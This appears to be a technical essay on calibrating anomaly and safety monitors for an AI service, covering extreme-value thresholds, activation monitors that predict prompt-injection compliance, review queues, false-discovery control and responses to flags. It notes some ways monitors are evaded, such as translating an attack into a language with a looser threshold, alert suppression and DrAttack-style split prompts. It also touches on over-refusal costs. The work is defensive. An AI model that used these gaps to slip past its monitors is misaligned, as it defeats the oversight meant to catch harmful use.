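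$$P(X > t + y \mid X > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how far scores above $t$ typically exceed it. The shape $\gamma$ describes how quickly extreme scores become rare. If $\gamma$ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large scores continue to occur. If $\gamma$ is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and if $\gamma$ is negative, the scores have a maximum.

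The method starts by setting $t$ at the score that 2% of the reference set exceeds. It then subtracts $t$ from each of those $N_t$ scores and finds the $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ that make the resulting excesses most probable. For a permitted rate $q$ and $n$ reference scores, the threshold is

$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

As an invented example, a reference set of 10,000 conversations has $t = 75$, 200 excesses and a fitted scale of $\sigma = 4$. At a rate of $q = 0.012\%$, $qn/N_t$ is 1.2/200, or 0.006. If the fitted shape is zero, the formula becomes $t - \sigma\ln(0.006)$, which gives a threshold of 95.5. Only one or two of the reference conversations should score that high.

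With 200 excesses, the standard error of the fitted shape $\gamma$ is about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

| True shape | Correct threshold for 0.012% | Flags a day at a threshold of 95.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 91.0 | 150 |
| 0 | 95.5 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 101.7 | 3,200 |

Using more excesses makes the estimate steadier, but the extra ones have to come from further down the distribution, where the Pareto curve no longer fits well. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires only 30 excesses, which would give $\gamma$ a standard error of about 0.18. It describes its 1% target as "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

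A heavy tail can also push the threshold too high to be of practical use. For this reason, *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which uses the same theory to make one kind of error extremely rare, assumes that $\gamma$ is zero or negative.

Benign novelty is a more serious problem for a novelty flag. Siffer and colleagues designed their method for a single stream of values whose distribution has one peak, and the basic version assumes the values are independent and their distribution doesn't change. In the toy example, the top 2% of scores come mostly from familiar conversations. A curve fitted to those scores continues smoothly and puts the threshold near 4.25, but benign novelty forms a separate cluster at higher scores. A reference set of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten benign novel ones, too few to change the fit much, so the threshold would produce thousands of extra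 flags.

The published tests don't show how well the method extrapolates. Siffer and colleagues ran it on 15,000 values from a normal distribution with a 0.1% target, and the threshold came close to the correct value. By the end, about 15 of those values would lie above the correct threshold, so the data were nearly enough to estimate it without a model. On network traffic with a 0.01% setting, the method caught 86% of attack flows with a false-alarm rate just under 4%. That rate isn't directly comparable to the setting, because the setting applies to 50-millisecond windows, whereas the false-alarm rate counts every flow inside a flagged window. Asadi's tests went no lower than 0.1% and didn't cover rates too low for the data to measure directly.

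*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls a threshold of this kind "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". Gao goes further and does not extrapolate. If no observed reference score meets the high-confidence bound, Gao sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector raises no alarms until more data arrives.

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong threshold would do. If a flag only adds a conversation to a queue, getting 3,200 flags instead of 1,200 is a nuisance, but the team notices it on the first day, so an extrapolated threshold is a reasonable start. If a flag automatically blocks a user, the same error harms thousands of people before anyone corrects it, so Gao's rule is safer. For the invented service as a whole, a day of live traffic makes extrapolation unnecessary.

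### Four activation monitors at fixed alarm rates

Gao tested how thresholds chosen by the high-confidence bound perform on new data. The monitors in the study learn from labelled examples to predict a specific outcome, mostly from a language model's activations, so they are not novelty detectors. But their thresholds must be chosen in the same way, and Gao found several ways the choice can fail.

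Such monitors are usually judged by a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no review team could use.

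The study covers four settings:

- Models Under Pressure, where the monitor recognises messages about high-stakes situations.
- LASR, where it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- AgentDojo, where an agent reads a tool's output that contains hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
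- ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicts whether its task will fail.

Gao calibrated by task instead of by row of data, because repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent evidence. In AgentDojo, for example, the agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao counted those attempts as one unit, using the highest score among the safe ones. In the table, "combined" monitors use the visible text as well as the activations.

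| Setting and monitor | Safe units for calibration | AUROC | Recall at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 5% setting | Recall at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
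| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last token | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. The results differ partly because that AUROC compares individual attempts, while recall counts cases. Gao had also required 40 positive cases in advance, so the study labels this evidence insufficient. Even so, a developer who saw only the AUROC would have no reason to expect the monitor to miss every positive case.

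Gao distinguishes three requirements that a single grade combines: enough data to set a threshold, scores that separate the two classes at that threshold, and transfer from the calibration data to deployment.

Gao set no threshold for ST-WebAgentBench because it has only 23 safe units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm rate. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms of any kind, so counting this as a 0% false-alarm rate would be misleading.

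LASR had plenty of data, but its problem at the 5% setting was that many of the requests the model refused scored no higher than the highest-scoring ones it answered. Assigning more data to calibration did not fix this overlap. MOOD's insecure code conversations are a more extreme case, because the score hardly distinguishes them from safe ones and a larger reference set cannot change that.

On AgentDojo, thresholds set to limit false alarms to 10% exceeded that rate on the test cases. The last-token monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which put its true false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. It raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). A text-only monitor and a combined one each raised 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets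 had different user tasks, and the bound doesn't cover that kind of change.

Even when a threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate, recall in one setting may not carry over to another. Blakely compared detectors at a 0.1% false-alarm rate on a simulated process and a real plant. The best classical detector flagged every reading disturbed by an artificial flow oscillation in the simulation, but only 6% of such readings at the plant.

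The choice of unit greatly affected Gao's results. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor's recall was 35.7% with only the first attempt at each AgentDojo case and 5.3% with all ten attempts. More attempts give a safe case more chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold, but they also change which cases count as positive. A threshold from a test with ten attempts therefore can't be assumed to suit a service in which the agent tries once.

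Gao also retrained the LASR monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. Still, the 10% result shows that a monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the false-alarm rate where it will be used.

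### Separate thresholds for languages and products

The false-alarm rate can be much higher in one group of cases than it is overall. At AgentDojo's 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both were in cases involving the workplace messaging program Slack, which had a false-alarm rate of 14.3%.

The same thing happens whenever one group's ordinary scores are higher than another's. In the toy example, suppose 5% of conversations are in a second language whose scores are 20% higher throughout. A single threshold of 4.40 then gives 1,200 flags a day. Half of those flags come from the second language, and a harmless conversation in it is 19 times as likely to reach a reviewer as one in the main language.

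With a separate reference set for each language, the thresholds become 4.25 and 5.10. The second language then accounts for 60 of the 1,200 daily flags, which matches its share of traffic. Its users no longer face extra scrutiny for their language, and the reviewers who read it no longer handle half of the team's work. Separate reference sets also suit different products, since ordinary traffic for one, such as a coding tool, may be unusual for another, such as a companionship app.

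However, each group needs its own data. If 10,000 conversations a day are in Swahili, the service collects the minimum of 24,963 in two and a half days. A language with 100 conversations a day would need eight months, and by then the earliest conversations may be out of date. Confidence that every threshold is right also falls as the number of groups grows. With 50 groups and 95% confidence in each threshold, the chance that all 50 are right is about 8%, assuming their errors are independent. Restoring 95% confidence in all 50 together would take about 57,600 reference conversations per group.

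Small groups don't need such precision if the only concern is reviewers' workload. Even if the 100-conversation language had ten times the intended flag rate, it would add about one flag every eight days. A service could therefore set separate thresholds for its largest languages and products, and combine small groups whose scores on ordinary traffic look similar.

As with chats and agent tasks, equal flag rates are a poor use of reviews if most true anomalies come from one group, and Gao mentions the option of setting a different limit for each group in advance. Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. In the two-language example, an attack that scores 4.8 in either language is flagged in the main language but not in the other, so an attacker who discovers this only has to translate the attack into the other language.

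## Fixed thresholds, ranked queues and cost rules

A threshold chosen from a reference set suits the traffic in that set, but live traffic varies from day to day. Other rules for allocating the same 1,200 reviews depend on the day's volume, the cost of a review, or the share of flags that are false. Most of them apply different cutoffs to the same ranked list of scores, so their results differ mainly on unusual days.

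We can compare these methods on three invented days. An ordinary day has 10 million conversations and 10 true anomalies, a holiday has 6 million conversations and 6 anomalies, and a day with an attack wave has 10 million conversations and 5,000 anomalies. Scores follow the toy example with two activations, and there is no benign novelty unless stated otherwise. True anomalies' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.41 and a standard deviation of 1, so 20% of them exceed 4.25.

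### A fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold, the detector flags a conversation as soon as it arrives if its score is above 4.25. Two conversations with the same score get the same treatment on any day, which makes the rule easy to test and explain.

The workload varies, however. An ordinary day produces about 1,200 flags. A holiday produces about 720, which leaves 480 reviews unused. The attack wave produces 2,200 flags, of which 1,000 are true anomalies. If the team reads the flags in order of arrival, it finds about 550 of the anomalies that day and carries 1,000 flags over to the next, including the other 450.

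### A threshold tied to the alert rate

A team can instead fix the number of flags and adjust the threshold to the volume of traffic. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) develops this rule for computer networks, where thousands of detectors may run at once and nobody has time to tune each one.

Their detectors use a probability model of normal traffic. An input's p-value is the total probability of all outcomes that are no more likely than it under the model. Since p-values have the same scale for every detector, one threshold $\beta$ can serve them all. The theorem is

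$$\text{expected alerts} \le \beta \times \text{number of inputs}$$

The bound holds because an input drawn from the model has a p-value of $\beta$ or less with probability at most $\beta$, and adding these probabilities over all inputs gives the bound's value. The operator therefore sets $\beta = M/N$ to allow $M$ alerts among $N$ inputs.

For the invented service, $\beta$ is the permitted flag rate of 0.012%. On the holiday, $\beta$ rises to 0.02%, and the threshold in the toy example drops from 4.25 to 4.13. The team then has a full day's work and finds 1.4 true anomalies on average instead of 1.2.

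Bridges and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic network traffic, in which programs imitated ordinary users and an attacker. They gave each of 1,246 internal addresses two detectors that updated after every observation. The detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. With a limit of one alert a minute, the theorem gives a fixed $\beta$ of 0.0215%. An adaptive version recalculated $\beta$ every minute from the previous minute's traffic. The researchers compared the fixed and adaptive thresholds with two p-value thresholds that are conventional in other studies.

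| p-value threshold | Alerts a minute | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, by convention | About 50 | Not given | Not given |
| 0.3%, by convention | About 14 | 7.6% | 72.6% |
| 0.0215%, from the theorem | 0.64 | 0.40% | 86.0% |
| Adaptive | 0.43 | 0.21% | 31.9% |

Both versions kept the average below the limit, while the conventional thresholds exceeded it 14-fold and 50-fold. The adaptive version spread the alerts more evenly, with up to four in most minutes, but it still raised nearly 50 alerts when the attack began.

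Its precision was much lower because traffic nearly doubled during the attack, which tightened the threshold just when there were anomalies to detect. Bridges and colleagues attribute the increase to how they merged the attack data with the background data. But a real attack can also bring extra traffic, and they acknowledge that an attacker who floods the network could force the threshold towards zero. Their remedy is a separate detector that monitors traffic volume.

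The theorem also depends on the model fitting the data. On real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers, a threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60. The detector assumed a bell curve fitted to the most typical 85% of the data, but the traffic had far more extreme values than that curve implies. Conformal p-values, which rank a score against a reference set, don't need such a model, though live traffic must still resemble the reference set.

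The bound applies only to the average, so it doesn't cap the flags on any single day. During the attack wave, the service has its usual 10 million conversations, $\beta$ stays at 0.012%, and the detector raises the same 2,200 flags as it would with the fixed threshold.

### The 1,200 highest scores each day

With a ranked queue, the service sorts all the scores at the end of each day, and the team reads the 1,200 highest-scoring conversations. This keeps the workload constant and requires neither p-values nor a reference set. If an update to the monitor raised every score by 10%, the team would still read the same conversations.

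The team reads 1,200 conversations a day, even when there are no true anomalies. During the attack wave, about 730 of the 1,200 are true anomalies, compared with the 550 it would find by reading fixed-threshold flags in order of arrival. Another 270 true anomalies score above 4.25 but never reach a reviewer unless the service carries them over.

Daily ranking also delays review, because the service can't know the day's highest scores until the day is over. If conversations arrive evenly, the average one waits 12 hours for its final rank. Hourly batches of 50 shorten the wait but handle bursts badly. If the whole attack wave arrived within one hour, reviewers would read at most 50 of its conversations.

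Bridges and colleagues note that a team that can rank the previous day's alerts does not need their algorithm. Thresholds and ranking also work well together. A threshold can flag conversations immediately, and the team can read the waiting flags from the highest score down. During the attack wave, a team reading in that order finds about 730 true anomalies on the first day and leaves the other 270 in the queue.

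### Reviews that pay for themselves

None of these rules considers whether 1,200 is a sensible number of reviews. Suppose a review costs $c$, catching a true anomaly averts a loss of $L$, and a conversation has probability $p$ of being a true anomaly. The expected benefit of the review is $pL$, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $5 and catching a true anomaly saves $1 million, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a true anomaly exceeds one in 200,000. Reviewing a random conversation, where the chance is one in a million, is not worth it, because the service would spend $5 for an expected benefit of $1.

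A high score changes this. In the toy example, a true anomaly is about 550 times as likely as a familiar conversation to score almost exactly 4.25. A conversation with that score therefore has about a 550 in a million chance, or one in 1,800, of being a true anomaly. Reviewing it costs $5 and averts an expected loss of $550.

Reviewing a conversation is worth the cost if it scores above 2.74, and about 233,000 conversations a day do. The next table shows what larger teams would find if each team read the highest-scoring conversations first.

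| Reviewers | Reviews a day | True anomalies found a day | Chance at the lowest score read | Expected loss averted by the last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,800 | $550 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2.5 | 1 in 3,100 | $320 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 6,400 | $160 |
| 3,900 | 233,000 | 7.5 | 1 in 200,000 | $5 |

A team of 20 can't do every review that pays, so it should do the most valuable ones. This raises the bar from $c/L$ to

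$$p > \frac{c+\lambda}{L}$$

where $\lambda$ is the net value of one more review. With 1,200 reviews a day, the last one averts $550 and costs $5, so $\lambda$ is $545. Another reviewer, who would do 60 such reviews, is worth about $33,000 a day to the service.

A new reviewer would read conversations just below the current threshold, so the decision to hire one should depend on the value of the last review. With two true anomalies in 1,200 flags, the average review is worth about $1,700, three times as much as the last one, so using the average would overstate the value of hiring.

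These values depend on numbers that nobody knows well. If true anomalies were a tenth as common, the last review would be worth $55, which still justifies a larger team. If catching an anomaly prevented a loss of only $10,000, the bar would be one in 2,000 and the present team would be about the right size. $L$ is only the loss that the review prevents, which may be much smaller than the total harm if the reviewer reads the conversation two days later.

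The cost rule is most useful for decisions that don't depend on exact figures. For example, reviewers shouldn't sit idle on a holiday, because reviewing conversations that score just below 4.25 is still worth far more than $5. During the attack wave, the next conversation below the team's cut-off has about a one in three chance of being a true anomaly, which is a strong reason to call in extra staff if the team notices the wave in time.

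### Controlling the share of false flags

Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where someone may have to review each suspicious transaction and contact the customer. Limiting the share of false flags reduces the amount of this work that is wasted.

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For $m$ conversations and a target false share of $\alpha$, it works as follows:

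1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with a bar of $\alpha k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its bar.
4. Flag the $k$ conversations with the smallest p-values.

With ten conversations and a target of 20%, the bars are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.075, and the rest exceed 0.2. The third p-value is above its bar of 0.06, but the fourth is below 0.08, so the procedure flags all four. Ten ordinary conversations would produce an average of 0.75 p-values at or below 0.075. If that average is the number of false flags among the four, the false share is about 19%, which is within the 20% target.

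Conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a reference set, which complicates the proof. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below the target, on average over possible reference sets.

#### The size of the reference set

For the invented service to flag ten conversations with a target false share of 50%, the tenth smallest p-value must be at most

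$$\frac{0.5 \times 10}{10{,}000{,}000} = 5 \text{ in } 10 \text{ million}$$

The service needs about 2 million reference conversations to get a conformal p-value that small. It needs 20 million, or two days of traffic, to flag a single conversation.

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a general rule that the reference set should have about $m/(\alpha k)$ members, where $k$ is the number of anomalies the procedure could detect if it knew the exact distribution of ordinary scores. With a much smaller set, the procedure still controls the false share but misses anomalies it could have found. The paper applies the method to a search for faint galaxies, with about 3.3 million measurements to test and a reference set of the same size.

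Bates and colleagues provide adjusted p-values that make the guarantee hold, with a chosen confidence, for the service's own reference set rather than only on average across reference sets. At 90% confidence, one version raises the smallest possible p-value about 4.6-fold, so ten flags would require roughly 9 million reference conversations.

#### What a 50% false share means

On an ordinary day, the ten true anomalies rarely score high enough to pass such strict thresholds. Any flags are then almost certainly all false, which makes the false share 100%. If there are no flags, the false share is zero by the usual definition. With a reference set of 20 million, the average false share is almost exactly the 50% target, by Mary and Roquain's theorem. The procedure therefore raises only false flags on about half of such days and no flags on the rest. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery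 Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this gap between the average false share and the false share in a particular batch.

In these theorems, a flag is also "false" only if the conversation comes from the same distribution as the reference set. If the set has no Swahili, a harmless conversation in Swahili counts as a correct discovery, and a queue full of such conversations would meet the target. If the set is live traffic that contains true anomalies at their usual rate, those anomalies are part of the reference distribution, and the procedure can reliably detect only an increase in them.

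A fixed threshold works best when anomalies increase. During the attack wave, it flags about 1,830 conversations, half of them true anomalies, without anyone changing a setting. That is still about 630 more than the 1,200 the team can read in a day. On other days, it leaves nearly all of those 1,200 reviews unused, although they would have been worth doing under the cost rule. Keeping the team busy on an ordinary day would require a target of about 99.8%.

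Limiting the share of flags that are false makes more sense when a flag itself has consequences, such as suspending an account, because a false flag then costs far more than a $5 review.

#### Deciding before the batch is complete

As *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, whereas an online rule may use only its earlier decisions. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) applies a modified version of the procedure to a moving set of recent points as a compromise, and notes that the method's errors are very sensitive to the size of the reference set.

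Fully online rules work like a budget. In a family of rules called LORD, each test has its own p-value threshold $\alpha_t$, and the thresholds must satisfy

$$\frac{\text{sum of all thresholds so far}}{\text{number of flags so far, or 1 if there are none}} \le \alpha$$

Each test uses some of the budget, and each flag adds to it. With a target of 50%, the invented service can use at most 0.5 before its first flag. Dividing that evenly among the first day's 10 million conversations gives each a threshold of 5 in 100 million and leaves nothing for the second day. LORD avoids running out by making the thresholds smaller and smaller, but after a long stretch without flags they are so close to zero that it can't flag anything, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

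Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, let the rule gradually forget its past. Each decision's weight shrinks by a factor $\delta$ with every new input, which keeps the threshold from falling below

$$\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small smoothing constant. In simulations with as few as one anomaly in 10,000 inputs, standard rules found almost nothing when anomalies were very rare. The forgetful versions continued to find some, but their precision fell. A separate experiment gave about the same trade-off between precision and recall as a fixed threshold, so the advantage is that an operator can choose the target in advance, not that the rule detects more.

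For the invented service, that advantage mostly disappears. To produce 1,200 flags a day at the minimum threshold, with a target of 50% and $\eta$ set to 1, the rule would have to forget so quickly that its memory covers only about 4,200 conversations, or 36 seconds of traffic. Most 36-second periods contain no flags and count as having no false ones, so the average stays below 50% even though nearly every flag in the queue is false.

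### Five rules on three days

The next table gives the approximate number of flags each rule produces, or the approximate number of reviews if the rule selects cases for review directly. The cost rule assumes a $1 million loss and a team that can do at most 1,200 reviews.

| Rule | Holiday | Ordinary day | Attack wave | When the decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 4.25 | 720 | 1,200 | 2,200 | At once |
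| Alert rate of 1,200 a day | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,200 | At once, if traffic is predictable |
| 1,200 highest scores | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | End of the day |
| Cost rule | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200, with a strong case for more staff | At once or in a batch |
| False share of 50% | None or a few | None or a few | 1,830 | End of the day |

For a queue of human reviews, the best choice is a threshold tied to the daily alert rate, with the team reading flags in order of value rather than arrival. This keeps the review queue full on the holiday, flags cases immediately every day and puts the most valuable reviews first during a wave. A daily rate is enough because this team doesn't need the same number of flags every hour. The team can then use the cost rule to guide staffing. It will also need to adjust the threshold when the scores themselves change, which it can't detect by counting traffic.

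### Ranking by chance and stakes

The most novel conversations can be less worth reviewing than those with lower scores. Suppose the service has the 10,000 benign novel conversations from the earlier example, whose scores average 4.25. True anomalies average 3.41, so the highest scores belong mostly to benign novel conversations. A conversation scoring 4.7 then has about a one in 2,500 chance of being a true anomaly, while one scoring 6 has only a one in 6,200 chance, so a team that reviewed the highest scores first would start with the less likely anomaly.

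Some mistakes could also do more harm than others. The agent in this invented table can make payments, and its task takes longer to read than a chat.

| Conversation | Chance of a true anomaly | Loss averted | Expected benefit of a review | Minutes to read | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strange chat about a game | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | 7 | $1.40 |
| Strange chat about medicine doses | 1 in 5,000 | $1 million | $200 | 7 | $29 |
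| Slightly strange payment task | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | $250 | 25 | $10 |

The game ranks first by probability alone, the payment task by expected benefit, and the medicine chat by benefit per minute. Ranking by benefit per minute suits a team limited by reading time, because a reviewer could read three or four chats like the medicine one in 25 minutes.

Nobody can precisely estimate the losses from missed anomalies, but a team can sort products into a few tiers and give each a rough weight. Reviewers' findings can improve the estimates of how likely an item in each score range is to be a true anomaly, although at two true anomalies a day this takes months. The main danger is that a tier with a low weight gets no reviews. The team would then never learn that it had underestimated the risk there, so it should reserve some reviews for every tier.

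### One review for many flags

When many flags have the same cause, grouping similar ones saves more time than any reordering. Systems that monitor computers already do this with repeated alarms. Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021) describe two such rules in *Merlion*, Salesforce's open-source library for time series. One raises an alarm only if two high scores occur within a short window, such as an hour. The other suppresses alarms for a period, such as two hours, after an earlier one, on the assumption that they belong to the same incident. Merlion's post-processing includes both rules by default, and Bhatnagar and colleagues write that one or both often raise precision greatly without hurting recall.

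Whether that holds for an AI monitor depends on how long an attack lasts. The earlier service handles 10 million agent tasks of 50 steps each, and this example assumes that the steps' scores are independent. To keep flags at 1,200 a day, the threshold must be 5.09 if one high score is enough to flag a task, but it can drop to 4.02 if the rule requires two. The table shows the share of attacks that each rule catches when the attack's steps score like the true anomalies above.

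| Attack | One score above 5.09 | Two scores above 4.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 21% | 41% |
| One step | 5% | Almost none |

Requiring two scores nearly doubles recall for the longer attack but misses the short one. The gain is smaller if harmless alarms cluster in the same tasks.

Suppression is riskier. If a user's harmless message in a new language raises a flag at 9:00, a two-hour rule hides any flag from that account until 11:00, including one for a dangerous request at 10:00. A computer's repeated alarms often have one cause, but two strange messages from the same person may be unrelated. A safer version attaches later flags to the first one and shows them to the reviewer together. It also lets a later flag through if its score or stakes are much higher.

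A service can also group flags across accounts by matching wording or similar activations. If the 1,000 true anomalies flagged during the attack wave are copies of one jailbreak, reviewers may be able to settle them all with a few reviews. The remaining 1,200 flags almost exactly match the team's daily capacity, so the wave no longer causes a backlog. When the service estimates the benefit of a review, it should count every flag the review would settle, which moves large groups up the queue.

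A group of flags that seems harmless can still contain a true anomaly. Suppose 3,000 flags come from new Swahili-speaking customers and one of them is a true anomaly. A reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 300 has a 10% chance. If a random sample of 300 contains no true anomalies, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that they make up less than about 1% of the group, which could still be as many as 30 conversations.

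Reviewers can lower this risk by first reading a random sample to learn what the group has in common, then reading the members with the highest stakes and those farthest from the group's centre. Everything in Swahili is far from the reference set, so a request in Swahili for help with a weapon may look ordinary among all the flags but stand out among 3,000 greetings and jokes in the same language. This works only if the monitor's activations capture differences in meaning as well as language.

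## What happens to a flagged input

While a flag waits for review, the service must let the conversation continue, pause it, limit what the assistant may do, or end it. It must choose before anyone knows whether the flag is correct. At the invented service's usual threshold, only about one flag in 600 marks a true anomaly, so any inconvenience affects about 599 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

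### Six responses and their costs

| Response | If the flag is false | If the flag is true |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Storage, and some loss of privacy | The harm goes ahead, but investigators can find the record later |
| Second automatic check | Some computing and a short delay | Helps only if the second check recognises the problem |
| Human review afterwards | Seven minutes of a reviewer's time | Too late for this conversation, but it can stop the next one |
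| Human review before the action | Seven minutes, and the user has to wait | Prevents the harm if the reviewer recognises it |
| Reduced permissions | The user loses some tools or gets a weaker model | Limits the harm to what the assistant can still do |
| Refusal | The user gets no help | Stops this attempt, but the user can rephrase and try again |

Human review before an action suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. If the reviewers work only one shift, the wait can last overnight. A company paying an invoice may accept that delay, but someone having a casual chat won't. For most chats, review has to come afterwards, when its main use is to stop the account's user from repeating the behavior.

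A service can reduce permissions without a reviewer, so it can do this in far more than 1,200 conversations a day. An agent might still be able to read files but not delete them or send email. In a chat, the service can switch to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a switch triggered by the question "What is protein?" The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

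Anthropic had also planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers for users who seemed to be developing rival models. After an outcry, it instead switched those users to Claude Opus 4.8 and told them so. Telling users about a restriction gives attackers useful information, but it also lets harmless users rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. When nearly all flags are false, the benefit to harmless users should usually outweigh the help to attackers.

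Refusing a flagged input also doesn't require a reviewer, but even a small rise in refusals affects many people. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*, the classifiers reduced successful jailbreaks by 81.6% and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The same increase in the invented service's conversations would mean 38,000 more refusals a day, about 32 times as many conversations as the review team can read daily.

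### From "safe" to "unknown"

A novelty flag can also make the monitor abstain, which means it reports "unknown" instead of a verdict such as "safe". For the failed playlist call, this reflects the monitor's uncertainty better than a confident guess would. However, the software that receives the verdict still has to send the answer or hold it back, so someone must decide in advance which it does when the verdict is "unknown".

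When the detector labels an input "unknown", the service can let it continue or stop it. Engineers call these defaults failing open and failing closed. Failing open changes nothing for the user, and a true anomaly goes through as before unless the service also records or reviews it. Failing closed turns every flag into a refusal. Rapidflare, which supplies AI agents to other companies, describes a fail-open design in which a query goes through if the safety check itself fails, for example because of a network timeout.

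A novelty flag should change the monitor's verdict to "unknown" only when that verdict was "safe". Suppose the monitor correctly labels a strange Base64 request "unsafe" and the novelty detector also flags it. If the flag changed the verdict to "unknown" and the system let unknown requests continue by default, adding the detector would let through a request that the monitor had already caught.

### Chow's reject rule

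Chow's reject rule, which comes from early work on machines that read characters, gives the conditions under which abstaining is worthwhile. Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and an abstention cost $d$. If the monitor's preferred label has probability $q$ of being right, giving that verdict costs $1-q$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$1-q > d, \quad\text{or}\quad q < 1-d$$

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the monitor should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. With two labels, the preferred one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the monitor should never abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error.

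For a safety monitor, the two kinds of error have different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation is dangerous, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $B$ the cost of refusing a harmless user and $c$ the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right and act in time. The expected costs are $pL$ for letting the conversation through, $(1-p)B$ for refusing and $c$ for review. Review is the cheapest of the three when

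$$\frac{c}{L} < p < 1-\frac{c}{B}$$

The cost rule from the comparison of queues gives the lowest anomaly probability at which review is worthwhile. In a hypothetical case where a review costs $5, a missed anomaly costs $10,000 and a refusal costs $50, review is the best choice when the probability of a true anomaly is between 0.05% and 90%.

| Chance of danger | Let through | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
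|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $50 | $5 | Let through |
| 1 in 600 | $17 | $50 | $5 | Review |
| 50% | $5,000 | $25 | $5 | Review |
| 95% | $9,500 | $2.50 | $5 | Refuse |

The rule depends on $p$ being calibrated, which means that about 10% of the conversations given a 10% chance of danger really are dangerous. Developers can check this on familiar data, but the result may not hold for novel inputs, where a monitor can give extreme probabilities that are wrong. Suppose the monitor gives a strange conversation only a 0.034% chance of danger, so letting it through seems to cost $3.40 on average, less than a review. If 1% of conversations like it are dangerous, the average cost is actually $100.

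*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts with a similar abstention band. It decides confident cases immediately and sends predictions near the threshold to a person or a slower language model. The band helps with some disguised attacks, because harmless framing moves a prompt into the region between the harmful and benign clusters. It doesn't help with attacks that the filter confidently labels safe. Prompts from some attacks score so uniformly that a band catches nearly all of them or nearly none. For example, scores for DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, had a standard deviation of only 0.008.

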